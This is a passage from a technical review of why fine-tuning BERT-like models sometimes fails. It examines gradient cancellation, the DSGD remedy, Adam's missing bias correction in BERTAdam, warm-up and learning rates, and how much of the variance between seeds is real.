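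Real batches usually don't split so evenly. If the classes are equally common, a random batch of 16 has eight of each only about 20% of the time. A split of ten to six leaves an average gradient of −⅛h, a quarter the size of a single example's. This gradient pushes the output for every input towards the class that was more common in the batch, whichever class the input belongs to, and the next batch may push it back.

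When the classes are unequal in size, the gradients cancel at a different probability. On MRPC, where 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, they cancel when the model gives "paraphrase" a probability of 0.68 for every pair: 0.68 × (−0.32) + 0.32 × 0.68 = 0. Such a model ignores its input, and its loss stays flat at about 0.63.

Bui and Wang fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on COPA, a task that involves choosing the more plausible cause or effect. At each step, they measured the cosine similarity between the combined gradient of the correctly classified examples and that of the wrongly classified ones. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In a failed run, the similarity was negative in 90% of steps, below −0.5 in over 30%, and as low as −0.85. In a successful run, most values were above −0.25.

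These figures confirm that the gradients oppose each other in a failed run, but any collapsed model would produce similar figures, whatever caused the collapse. When a model predicts the same label for every input, it gets all the examples of one class right and all the examples of the other wrong. If the two classes have nearly identical representations, their gradients must point in nearly opposite directions. The cancellation may therefore be a result of the collapse.

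Cancellation also doesn't explain the difference between layers. Where the representations are identical, it reduces the gradient by the same proportion in every layer, yet Mosbach and colleagues found large gradients in the top layers and tiny ones below. Something else must weaken the signal on its way down. Measuring each example's gradient separately in each layer could distinguish the two effects. If individual examples have large gradients in the bottom layers and only the batch average is small, the gradients are cancelling, but if the individual gradients are tiny there too, they have vanished.

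### Scaling down the correct examples

Bui and Wang's remedy, dynamic scaled gradient descent (DSGD), reduces the weight of the examples that the model already classifies correctly. Let G_W be the summed gradient of the wrongly classified examples in a batch of m, G_C that of the correct ones, and η the learning rate. The update at step t of T is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − (η/m) × (G_W + γG_C), with γ = t/T.

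At first the model learns almost entirely from its mistakes, and by the last step DSGD is the same as ordinary training. In the batch of 16 above, the two probabilities are tied. If the model picks the first class, the eight examples of that class count as correct. With γ = 0.1, their gradients add up to −0.4h instead of −4h, and the sum for the whole batch is 3.6h instead of zero.

This makes the weights change, but in the output layer it only shifts all 16 predictions together towards the second class. No change to that layer can separate inputs that share one vector. DSGD can help only if the lower layers still receive enough signal to separate the representations, or if it acts before the representations merge.

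In practice it worked very well with RoBERTa-large. These are accuracies over ten seeds, with the standard deviation after the mean:

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | DSGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 27,243 | 74.1 ± 14.5 | 84.0 ± 1.3 |
| COPA | 400 | 74.7 ± 15.7 | 88.1 ± 3.2 |
| RTE | 2,490 | 76.2 ± 15.4 | 83.6 ± 1.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 83.2 ± 7.4 | 85.7 ± 0.2 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 84.9 ± 5.3 | 88.4 ± 1.2 |
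| CoLA | 8,551 | 79.0 ± 8.5 | 84.9 ± 1.1 |
| Average | | 78.7 ± 11.1 | 85.8 ± 1.4 |

Most of DSGD's gain seems to come from avoiding failed runs. On CoLA, four ordinary runs at the majority baseline of 69.1% and six near 85.5% would match the mean and standard deviation of the ordinary runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, one run at the baseline of 62.2% and nine near 85.5% would do the same. If the runs split this way, the successful ones were about as good as those with DSGD. With Llama-3.2-1B, where ordinary runs varied much less, DSGD raised the average accuracy from 77.7% to 80.0%.

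#### Did the baseline follow the advice?

Bui and Wang say their ordinary runs followed the guidelines of Mosbach and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. If so, runs still fail even with the standard remedy of bias correction, a small learning rate and long training.

Their appendix does not support so strong a conclusion. They used AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately. It normally includes bias correction, so the failures probably happened with the correction switched on. The appendix lists six learning rates, from 0.000005 to 0.0003, but does not say which they used for which task. The highest is 15 times the 0.00002 that Mosbach and colleagues recommend. Training lasted three epochs on MRPC and CoLA, six on MultiRC and ten on the other three tasks, fewer than the 20 recommended for small datasets. The appendix lists a linear learning-rate schedule but no warm-up.

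Bias correction alone is therefore probably not enough to prevent failed runs of RoBERTa-large. Running the baseline with a learning rate of 0.00002, a warm-up and 20 epochs would show whether failed runs still occur with the complete recipe.

#### Does DSGD work for the stated reason?

Some of Bui and Wang's results do not fit their explanation well. Opposition between the gradients of correct and incorrect examples does not by itself make a run fail. When they repeated the failed COPA run with DSGD, it succeeded and its gradient norms rose, but the opposition was about as strong as before.

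They also tried the reverse schedule, in which γ falls from 1 to 0. None of these runs collapsed, even though the schedule leaves the first steps almost unchanged, and those are the steps in which they say cancellation is harmful. Some runs did collapse when γ was fixed at values above 0.1.

PCGrad, a method designed for models that learn several tasks at once, offers a more direct test. It removes from each of two gradients the part that opposes the other. Applied to correct and incorrect examples, it averaged 77.4% with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, no real improvement on ordinary fine-tuning. Bui and Wang suggest that PCGrad fails because it acts only when the gradients clearly oppose each other, but in their failed run the gradients did so most of the time. The test may not have been fair, since their printed pseudocode divides by a gradient's length instead of the squared length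 that the projection requires. If their code did the same, it removed the wrong amount.

#### What the theorems assume

Bui and Wang support the method with three theoretical results, and each needs assumptions that weaken it here.

They first argue that a model that has finished learning from the examples it gets wrong classifies every training example correctly, while one that has finished learning from the examples it gets right may not. The argument assumes a single-layer network, classes that a linear boundary can separate, and batches of one example, so gradients from different examples cannot cancel. They extend the result to deeper networks by requiring each example's gradient to be zero, which again excludes cancellation, the case they want to explain.

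The next theorem gives DSGD a tighter bound on the difference between two models trained from different seeds. The proof adds up the largest possible length of every step, and DSGD has shorter steps because it scales some gradients down. If half the examples are correct and γ is 0.2, the bound grows 40% more slowly, but lowering the learning rate by 40% would have the same effect, and not updating the model at all would give the tightest bound. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, with which smaller gradients do not generally mean shorter steps.

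The convergence theorem comes closest to the claim that DSGD can escape where ordinary training stalls. If the scaled gradients cancel at one step, γ will be different at the next, so they no longer cancel and the weights move. This requires G_W and G_C to stay the same between the two steps, which is true if each step uses the whole dataset but not if each draws a new batch. With the setting Bui and Wang used, it also requires G_W to be at least as large as G_C at every step. A collapsed model with both probabilities near one half breaks that condition whenever it gets 11 of 16 examples right, since the size of G_C is then 5.5h and that of G_W only 2.5h. Bui and Wang call the condition mild because one can cap γ at a low value, but low caps gave worse results in their experiments.

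None of this counts against the accuracy figures. DSGD may well prevent failed runs, for reasons that the theory does not capture.

### When representations merge

Vanishing and cancelling gradients can both result from the same event. In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a related failure in pretraining, using Post-LN models with 48 layers and about 180 million weights. They tracked how similar the vectors at different positions in a text are, on a scale where 1 means identical.

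At the start of training, attention makes the vectors more alike, because each position receives an average over the positions before it. Subtracting this averaging component from the attention weights removed most of this increase in similarity. Once the vectors are nearly identical, training makes them longer before each normalisation. The normalisation then divides the gradient by a larger number, and these reductions multiply over many layers. In one run that collapsed at about step 2,644, the gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude within ten steps, while those in the later layers changed much less. Mosbach and colleagues saw the same pattern in BERT.

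Gradients also cancel in this state. Wang and colleagues prove that a network with identical vectors at every position can do no better than predict each word in proportion to its frequency. When it predicts this way, the gradients in the collapsed layers are exactly zero, as in the batch of 16. After their models collapsed, the loss stayed close to the value expected from such predictions.

The account doesn't match fine-tuning exactly. Their models read text in one direction only, and the vectors that merged belonged to different positions in a text. In Bui and Wang's collapsed RoBERTa run, the summary vectors of different examples became nearly identical. But the account explains more of the evidence than either rival does alone, including the large gradients at the top, the tiny ones below and the flat loss. If it is right, the run fails mainly because representations merge, and small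 gradients prevent the network from separating them again.

Wang and colleagues do not know what triggers the collapse at a particular step, but whether it happened depended on the learning rate. The model trained stably for all 40,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0006, but collapsed about 650 steps after warm-up ended when the peak was 0.0008. In fine-tuning, too, the main suspected cause is a series of oversized steps early in the run.

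## How do bias correction and the learning rate shape the first steps?

In most of the early experiments, the oversized steps occurred because BERTAdam omits Adam's bias correction. In a short run, this omission makes the updates several times larger than expected from the chosen learning rate.

### Adam's equations and the correction

Call Adam's two running averages m, for the gradients, and v, for their squares. At step t, Adam receives the gradient g(t) and updates them:

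m(t) = β₁ × m(t−1) + (1 − β₁) × g(t)

v(t) = β₂ × v(t−1) + (1 − β₂) × g(t)²

The constants β₁ and β₂ determine how slowly the averages forget. With the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, m covers roughly the last 10 gradients and v the last 1,000. Adam then corrects both averages and moves the weight θ, using the learning rate η and the small constant ε in the denominator:

m̂(t) = m(t) / (1 − β₁^t)

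v̂(t) = v(t) / (1 − β₂^t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η × m̂(t) / (√v̂(t) + ε)

Kingma and Ba derive the correction by writing out the running average in full. After t steps,

v(t) = (1 − β₂) × [g(t)² + β₂ × g(t−1)² + … + β₂^(t−1) × g(1)²].

The coefficients of the squared gradients in v(t) form a geometric series that adds up to 1 − β₂^t. The remaining weight, β₂^t, is on the starting value of zero. If the squared gradient has the same expected value at every step, v(t) is on average 1 − β₂^t times that value, so dividing by 1 − β₂^t removes the bias. The derivation for m is the same, with β₁ in place of β₂.

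Laing and Orvieto (2025) object in *Simplifying Adam* that the expected gradient is unlikely to stay constant in the first steps unless the learning rate rises very gradually. This weakens the statistical argument for bias correction. But the correction also makes the gradients' coefficients add up to one, so the result is a weighted average of the gradients so far, even if they are changing.

Without the correction both averages are too small, and the two errors only partly cancel. After the first step, m is 10% of the gradient, while √v is √0.001, or about 3.2%, of its size. Their ratio is 3.2, where the corrected ratio would be 1. In general, leaving out the correction multiplies the length of step t by

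(1 − β₁^t) / √(1 − β₂^t).

Zhang and colleagues call this the bias ratio. It does not depend on the gradients, as long as they are large enough for ε to be negligible. With the usual constants, it first rises, because m loses its initial bias towards zero within a few dozen steps, and then falls slowly towards 1, because v takes thousands of steps to do the same.

### A short run on RTE

Suppose we fine-tune BERT-large on RTE for three epochs with batches of 32 and a peak learning rate of 0.00002. This takes 78 steps per epoch, or 234 in total, and the warm-up ends at about step 23. Learning rates below are in millionths, so the intended peak is 20.

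| Step | Scheduled learning rate | Bias ratio | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 10 | 6.6 | 69 |
| 23 (end of warm-up) | 20 | 6.0 | 121 |
| 100 | 13 | 3.2 | 41 |
| 234 (last) | close to 0 | 2.2 | close to 0 |

The nominal peak learning rate of 0.00002 thus acts like 0.00012. The effective rate passes the intended peak at step 5, early in the warm-up, and stays above it until about step 150. Over the whole run, the steps add up to about four times the intended length.

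Suppose that a single weight's gradient keeps the same sign and size throughout the 23 warm-up steps. The weight then moves by 0.00024 with the correction and by 0.0015 with BERTAdam. BERT's random starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, so these movements are about 1% and 8% of a typical weight.

Gradient clipping does not prevent this, because Adam's steps hardly depend on the gradients' overall scale. Zhang and colleagues and Mosbach and colleagues both used clipping, scaling down BERT's gradients whenever their overall norm exceeded 1.

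Omitting the correction enlarges the first steps much less for weights with very small gradients, because √v is at first so small that ε makes up much of the denominator. With ε at 0.000001, a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves by 6.5 times the learning rate at step 12, but one with a steady gradient of 0.000001 moves by only 0.65 times the learning rate. The bottom layers of BERT-large have small gradients when fine-tuning begins, so the oversized steps probably occur mainly in the upper layers, which is also where Mosbach and colleagues found the damage to word prediction after failed runs.

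### How the correction went missing

When Kingma and Ba introduced Adam in 2014, they tested it with and without bias correction. They trained a variational autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, using learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and values of β₂ from 0.99 to 0.9999. When β₂ was close to 1, training without the correction became unstable, especially in the first few epochs. The bias ratio explains the effect of β₂. With β₁ at 0.9, the first uncorrected step is the right length when β₂ is 0.99, but ten times too long when β₂ is 0.9999.

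BERTAdam followed four years later. Lin says in lecture slides from National Taiwan University that BERT "forgot" the bias correction. The developers may also have left it out deliberately, since they needed the optimiser for pretraining too, where the correction makes little difference over the many steps.

Other developers then copied the optimiser, and Zhang and colleagues list six libraries that adopted it, including Transformers, AllenNLP and GluonNLP. GluonNLP's documentation states that "the bias-correction terms are removed". But most researchers, including Phang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Dodge and colleagues, used whatever optimiser came with their library. Experiments by these three groups supplied most of the early evidence on failed runs.

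The Transformers library switched to the bias-corrected version of Adam by default on 11 July 2019. Hugging Face's *Source code for pytorch_transformers.optimization*, from an early release of the library, includes an option called "correct_bias", which is on unless the user turns it off to match the original BERT code. Mosbach and colleagues used the library with the option off to reproduce the standard BERT recipe, and with it on to test the correction.

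### Fifty seeds with and without the correction

Using the recipe from the worked example above, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with 50 seeds on RTE, MRPC, CoLA and the sentence-similarity task STS-B, first with BERTAdam and then with standard Adam. On RTE, 48% of the BERTAdam runs scored below 55%. With standard Adam's bias correction, the spread between seeds shrank sharply on all four tasks. BERTAdam also gave a higher average training loss, and its worst runs had a higher loss on every task, so the uncorrected runs were doing badly even on the training examples.

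They also report means and standard deviations for 20 runs with bias correction on each task. On RTE, the mean accuracy was 69.5% and the standard deviation was 2.5 points. A single run at the majority baseline of 52.5% would have made the standard deviation at least 3.9 points, so none of the 20 can have failed. The same calculation rules out failed runs on the other three tasks. If the true failure rate on RTE had still been 48%, the chance of 20 runs without a failure would have been about two in a million. A rate of up to about 14% is still possible.

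This comparison is the best evidence that oversized steps cause failed runs, because the two sets of runs differed only in the optimiser. It measured only losses and scores, so it does not show what the steps do to the network. They might make the representations of different inputs merge, as in the collapsed pretraining runs of Wang and colleagues.

#### Why small datasets suffered most

The correction made no difference on the full MNLI dataset, which has about 392,000 training examples. Over three runs of each kind, Zhang and colleagues got a mean test accuracy of 87.0% without it and 86.9% with it. The reason is the length of the run. The warm-up takes up a tenth of the steps, so on a large dataset it ends much later, when the bias ratio has almost fallen to 1. For the same recipe, the figures are:

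| Task | Steps | Warm-up ends at step | Bias ratio at that step | Effective peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 234 | 23 | 6.0 | 0.00012 |
| MRPC | 345 | 34 | 5.3 | 0.00011 |
| CoLA | 804 | 80 | 3.6 | 0.00007 |
| MNLI | about 36,800 | 3,680 | 1.01 | 0.00002 |

With BERTAdam, using a smaller dataset therefore unintentionally raised the peak learning rate. This largely explains why researchers blamed small datasets for failed runs.

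It also helps explain why longer training prevented failures when Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples using BERT's standard recipe without bias correction. On QNLI, training longer lowered the effective peak learning rate from about 0.00013 to 0.00002, even though the nominal learning rate was the same.

Longer training helped Zhang and colleagues too, even with bias correction on, but apparently in a different way, by letting runs that had not failed finish learning. Their three-epoch runs on 1,000 MNLI examples averaged 52.2% with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, which rules out even one run at the baseline of 32%.

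### Other learning rates and other models

Mosbach and colleagues tested bias correction by fine-tuning BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and ALBERT on RTE for three epochs, with batches of 16 and 25 seeds for each setting. The learning rates ran from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for BERT and from 0.00001 to 0.00003 for the other two. With the correction, BERT and ALBERT gave more stable results and could be trained with larger learning rates. RoBERTa was already more stable without it and improved less.

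For BERT, they also varied the number of epochs in a set of 450 runs. Leaving out bias correction clearly hurt performance after three epochs. Combining bias correction with longer training gave the best results, so they recommended 20 epochs. At some settings, the spread between seeds was small only because every run finished below the majority baseline.

RoBERTa's weaker response is probably due to its lower β₂. Mosbach and colleagues used each model's default settings, which for RoBERTa include a β₂ of 0.98 instead of 0.999. The average of squared gradients then covers only about the last 50 steps, so its initial bias toward zero fades much sooner. The table gives the bias ratio for both settings, and for a third in which β₁ and β₂ are both 0.95.

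| Step | β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 (BERT, ALBERT) | β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.98 (RoBERTa) | β₁ = β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 6.57 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 6.04 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| 47 | 4.63 | 1.27 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

For RoBERTa, the ratio never rises above about 1.55, and the first two steps are shorter than they would be with correction. With batches of 16, the warm-up on RTE ends at about step 47. At that point, a nominal rate of 0.00002 without correction acts like 0.00009 for BERT but only 0.000025 for RoBERTa, so correction changes RoBERTa's steps much less. Mosbach and colleagues do not test this explanation, and their RoBERTa runs also used stronger weight decay and no gradient clipping. One test would be to fine-tune RoBERTa with a β₂ of 0.999 and no correction, which should make it fail about as often as BERT if the explanation is right.

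#### Failures that remain with the correction

The correction does not prevent every failed run. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned four other large models with it, following the recipe published for each. BART was stable on all four tasks, but RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA, which are close relatives of BERT, each varied widely on at least one. If failed runs end near the majority baseline, the means and standard deviations over 20 seeds suggest roughly how many there were:

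| Model and task | Learning rate | Mean score ± standard deviation | Runs that probably failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, RTE | 0.00002 | 78.2 ± 12.1 | 3 or 4 |
| XLNet-large, CoLA | 0.00003 | 51.8 ± 22.5 | about 3 |
| ELECTRA-large, CoLA | 0.00005 | 62.1 ± 20.4 | about 2 |

A high learning rate might explain the ELECTRA failures, but the RoBERTa result is harder to explain. The RoBERTa runs used bias correction, a 122-step warm-up and the same small learning rate that works for BERT, and they lasted 2,036 steps, or about 13 epochs. This is close to the complete recipe that Bui and Wang's baseline lacked, yet some runs still seem to have failed. Replacing the top layers' weights with random numbers raised the mean to 83.5% and cut the standard deviation to 1.4 points, so the task's difficulty was not the problem. RoBERTa's failures must have some further cause, which may lie in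 the pretrained top layers.

### The case against the correction

Laing and Orvieto argue that developers should remove bias correction from Adam. They pretrained a language model with 160 million weights and 12 layers on 2.5 billion tokens (word pieces), with and without the correction. They tried a range of learning rates, with three seeds for each, and compared the models' perplexity on text held back from training.

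The results depended on the schedule and on the two constants:

| Schedule | β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 | β₁ = β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up over the first tenth of the run, then decay | same best result, but more sensitive to the learning rate without the correction | no difference |
| Constant learning rate | worse without the correction | slightly better without the correction |

The right-hand column follows from the formula for the bias ratio. When β₁ and β₂ have the same value β, the ratio simplifies to

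(1 − β^t) / √(1 − β^t) = √(1 − β^t),

which is always below 1. Leaving out the correction now shortens the early steps. With β at 0.95, the first step has 22% of its corrected length, the twelfth 68% and the forty-seventh 95%. The omission works as a short warm-up. This helps if the learning rate is otherwise constant, and it makes no visible difference if the schedule already includes a much longer warm-up.

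Laing and Orvieto repeated the comparison with β at 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and 0.9875, using one seed for each setting. With a constant learning rate, the best result was always worse with the correction than without it, and the gap widened as β increased. With a warm-up, the two versions were indistinguishable. Equal values matter in practice because earlier work, including Orvieto's own, had found that they generally work best for pretraining language models. In three image classification experiments, removing the correction made no clear difference with either pair of constants.

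#### Where the two sets of findings agree

This doesn't contradict the fine-tuning studies, because the experiments handled the learning rate differently. Laing and Orvieto searched for the best learning rate for each version of Adam and compared the best results. If uncorrected steps are too long, such a search can settle on a lower rate. Zhang and colleagues kept the rate at the customary 0.00002 and recorded the results. Their setup is closer to that of a researcher who copies a recipe without searching for a better rate.

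The length of the run also matters. Pretraining usually has a warm-up of thousands of steps, and the bias ratio is close to 1 by the end of it. Runs on the full MNLI dataset are also long, and Zhang and colleagues found no difference there either. For the constants used with BERT, Laing and Orvieto found that uncorrected runs were more sensitive to the learning rate, which agrees with Mosbach and colleagues' finding that uncorrected BERT runs tolerated only smaller learning rates.

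The pretraining experiments are also a weak test for occasional failures. If one run in five failed, all three seeds would still succeed about half the time. The experiments therefore show that a tuned run can reach a good result without the correction, but not that the correction is safe to remove from a short fine-tuning run with β₂ at 0.999.

An earlier result against the correction is weaker evidence. *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMB, a variant of Adam for very large batches. Removing the correction from LAMB did not lower accuracy in BERT pretraining or image classification, and the paper concluded that the correction has the same effect as warm-up. But LAMB rescales each layer's update so that its length depends on the size of that layer's weights. Multiplying Adam's ratio by six therefore hardly changes the update's length,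 so omitting the correction could not have produced oversized steps.

### Correction, warm-up or a smaller learning rate

All three remedies change the length of the steps. Apart from small effects of ε, an uncorrected run is identical to a corrected run whose learning rate at each step is multiplied by the bias ratio. A suitable schedule could therefore achieve anything the correction does, though the schedules people use in practice may not.

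#### Warm-up

An ordinary linear warm-up cannot replace the correction in a short run. With the usual constants, the bias ratio is still 2.2 at step 234, so even a warm-up lasting the whole RTE run would end at more than twice the intended rate. The ratio falls to 1.1 only at about step 1,750. In a run of 30,000 steps, a 10% warm-up lasts 3,000 steps, which is long enough to cover this period.

The correction cannot replace warm-up either, although several papers describe it as a kind of warm-up. Mosbach and colleagues call it Adam's "implicit warmup" because it multiplies BERTAdam's steps by a factor that starts well below 1 and ends at 1. Corrected Adam's first steps are therefore smaller than BERTAdam's, but they are still large in absolute terms. At step 1, m̂ is the gradient and √v̂ is its absolute value, so every weight with a non-negligible gradient moves by the full learning rate,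 in a direction set by a single batch, however noisy. Gradients with opposite signs can cancel in the average only in later steps. An explicit warm-up keeps the first steps short.

St John (2021), in *AdamD*, points out that the bias-correction factor is an odd warm-up. With the usual constants, it is 0.32 at step 1, falls to 0.15 at step 12 and only then begins to rise. With a β₁ of 0.9 and a β₂ of 0.95, it starts above 2. St John proposes correcting v but not m. For a weight with a steady gradient, the first step would then be a tenth of the learning rate and the twelfth about 72% of it, which is a brief warm-up. St John reports no training results, and a longer explicit warm-up would largely hide the difference.

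How long the warm-up needs to be depends on the peak learning rate. Yang You and colleagues give an example from BERT pretraining with AdamW. They used a batch size of about 16,000 and up to 31,250 steps, and their target F1 score was 90.5.

| Warm-up | Peak 0.0001 | Peak 0.0002 | Peak 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the steps | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| 10% | 86.0 | 88.5 | diverged |
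| 20% | 85.2 | 88.1 | 85.7 |

A longer warm-up made higher peak learning rates usable, but it did not improve the score at peaks that already worked. The table lists only one result per setting, so some may be due to chance. For example, two runs raised the learning rate by the same amount per step, but the one with a peak of 0.0001 and a 5% warm-up diverged, while the one with twice the peak and twice the warm-up did not. These divergences also happened during pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

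#### A smaller learning rate

Lowering the learning rate works even without bias correction, but it takes more steps. To bring BERTAdam's effective peak on RTE down to 0.00002, the nominal rate must be divided by six, to about 0.0000033. Because the bias ratio falls during the run, the later steps are then too short. The last steps are little more than a third of their corrected length, and all the steps together add up to about two-thirds of the corrected total, so the model may need a longer run. Mosbach and colleagues describe training for longer with a smaller learning rate as an alternative to the correction, which they found useful mainly for getting the best performance within three epochs.

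The learning rate still has to be small with bias correction on, because the correction only makes the actual rate match the chosen one. A corrected run on RTE with a nominal rate of 0.00012 would reach the same peak rate as the uncorrected run in the worked example, and would probably fail often too. Mosbach and colleagues therefore recommend combining the correction with the usual rate of 0.00002. This number does not carry over to newer models or other training methods, which have their own limits.

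For short fine-tuning runs with β₂ at 0.999, there is little reason to leave out bias correction. It needs no tuning and adds almost no computation, and on MNLI, where it was unnecessary, it did no harm. Anyone who leaves it out should search for a new learning rate rather than reuse one from a corrected run.

#### What libraries do now

Laing and Orvieto describe bias correction as universal in practical implementations of Adam, citing PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow, and they give 0.9 and 0.999 as PyTorch's default constants. A standard fine-tuning run today therefore includes the correction unless someone has deliberately removed it. Older code may still omit it, for example if a script written for the early Hugging Face optimiser sets "correct_bias" to False. An optimiser named BERTAdam, or one copied from the original BERT release, is also likely to lack the correction.

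## Why do runs with equal training loss score differently, and does longer training help?

Even runs that learn the task can end with different scores. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on RTE for 20 epochs, the development accuracy of ten successful runs varied considerably during training, although the training loss came close to zero. Among the 450 BERT models from their tests of bias correction, models with almost the same final training loss differed noticeably in accuracy. Accuracy did not fall even when the training loss was as low as 0.00001, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99999 for the correct class.

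They conclude that the instability has two parts. Some runs fail to optimise early in training, and the rest differ in how well they generalise to examples they did not train on. A training loss near zero shows only that a model fits the 2,491 training pairs. Many settings of its 340 million weights fit those pairs but can give different answers to the 278 pairs in the development set. With so few development pairs, part of the spread in scores could also be chance.

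### Two measures of stability

Mosbach and colleagues define stability in two ways. Let c be 1 if a model labels an example correctly and 0 if it does not:

variance of accuracy = variance over runs of [the mean of c over examples]

per-example variance = mean over examples of [the variance of c over runs]

The first measures how much the overall score changes from run to run, and the second measures how much the runs differ on the same example. Most papers, including theirs, report only the first, usually as a standard deviation.

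The standard deviation of accuracy across runs can miss differences in their predictions. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) gives an extreme example in which one model is right only on the first half of the test data and another only on the second half. Both have an accuracy of 50%, so the standard deviation is zero, yet they differ on every example. Du and Nguyen therefore also measure pairwise disagreement, the share of examples that two runs label differently, averaged over all pairs of runs. If a share p of the runs is right on an example, the variance of correctness on that example is p(1 − p). In a two-class task, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), so the disagreement rate is twice the per-example variance.

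Ten runs of BERT-large fine-tuned on RTE with different seeds had a mean accuracy of 71.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. But on average, two runs gave different predictions for 13.8% of the examples.

Zhou and colleagues report the share of examples on which two runs agree, rather than the share on which they disagree. For RoBERTa-large on BoolQ, the standard deviation of accuracy over five seeds was only 0.24 points. (They call it a variance, but their formula takes the square root.) Two runs still disagreed on 5.2% of the questions on average. Replacing one of these models with another would hardly change the accuracy, but it would change about one answer in 19.

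The figures in their most striking example contradict each other. On MRPC, they report a mean accuracy of 90.3% but say that two runs were both right on only 52.3% of the sentence pairs. If two models are each wrong on 9.7% of the pairs, their errors cover at most 19.4%, so both must be right on at least 80.6%. The BoolQ figures are consistent.

### How much of the spread is real?

The two measures together can show how much of the spread reflects better and worse models. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, derives an estimate that, for a test set of n examples, is approximately

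real variance = variance of accuracy − per-example variance ÷ n.

The last term is the variance that would arise if a run's errors on different examples were independent, like n separate coin flips. Some runs would then score higher on this test set by luck and have no advantage on a new one.

Jordan first tested this on image classifiers, training 60,000 of them that differed only in their random seed. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.03 points. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

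Jordan then fine-tuned both sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC:

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated real spread |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Picking the best of many runs is therefore nearly useless with BERT-base, but with BERT-large it finds models that really are better. But a few failed runs could explain most of BERT-large's standard deviation. If one run in 100 failed and scored 20 points below the others, that alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

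For RTE, Du and Nguyen tested on half of the development set, or about 139 examples. By the same estimate, their disagreement rate of 13.8% means a per-example variance of 0.069, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of √(0.069 / 139), or about 2.2 points. They measured 1.8 points, so there may have been no real difference in quality between their runs.

Mosbach and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.7 points over 25 seeds after 20 epochs, on all 278 development examples. They do not report how often their runs disagreed with each other. If the rate was the same as in Du and Nguyen's runs, chance would contribute 1.6 points and leave a real spread of about 2.2. Jordan also gives a shortcut for two-class tasks, in which the chance variance is the error rate divided by twice the number of examples. With this shortcut, chance contributes 2.4 points and the real spread is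 about 1.2. The shortcut assumes that two runs disagree as often as one run is wrong, but Du and Nguyen's runs disagreed only half that often, so it probably overstates the role of chance. By either estimate, some of the spread that Mosbach and colleagues attribute to generalisation comes from the small development set.

### Same score, different rules

Runs that score alike on one test can differ greatly on another. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, varying only the seed. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the development set, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. Of the 9,815 examples, 6,526 were labeled correctly by every model and 526 were labeled incorrectly by every model.

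They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but does not entail it. A model that looks only for shared words will get this wrong. On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, although guessing would give 50%. Most of the models had learned to rely on shared words, some much more than others, and one could not tell this from their MNLI scores.

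McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that training can reach equally easily, so the seed decides where a run ends up. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found evidence for this in the same models. They took pairs of models with weights θA and θB and computed the loss on ordinary MNLI examples for mixtures of the two,

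αθA + (1 − α)θB, with α between 0 and 1.

The loss stayed low along the whole line between two models that did well on the shared-word examples in HANS, and also between two that did badly. It rose to a barrier between a good model and a bad one. A barrier also separates failed runs from successful ones, but the good and bad models here have both learned the task.

Longer training does not reliably move a model from the worse group to the better one. Juneja and colleagues tracked models as they were fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions. Some models near the boundary between the groups moved into the better one, but those well inside the worse group became more firmly separated from the other models as training continued.

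### The 20-epoch recipe

For small datasets, Mosbach and colleagues recommend adding bias correction to the default recipe and training for 20 epochs, by which point the training loss is almost zero. The peak learning rate stays at 0.00002 and the schedule keeps its shape. On RTE, this means training for about 3,120 steps instead of 468.

They compared the two recipes using BERT-large and 25 seeds for each:

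| Task and score | Default recipe, mean ± standard deviation | Best run | 20-epoch recipe, mean ± standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, accuracy | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 71.1 |
| MRPC, F1 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 91.7 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation × 100 | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 64.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 | 65.3 |

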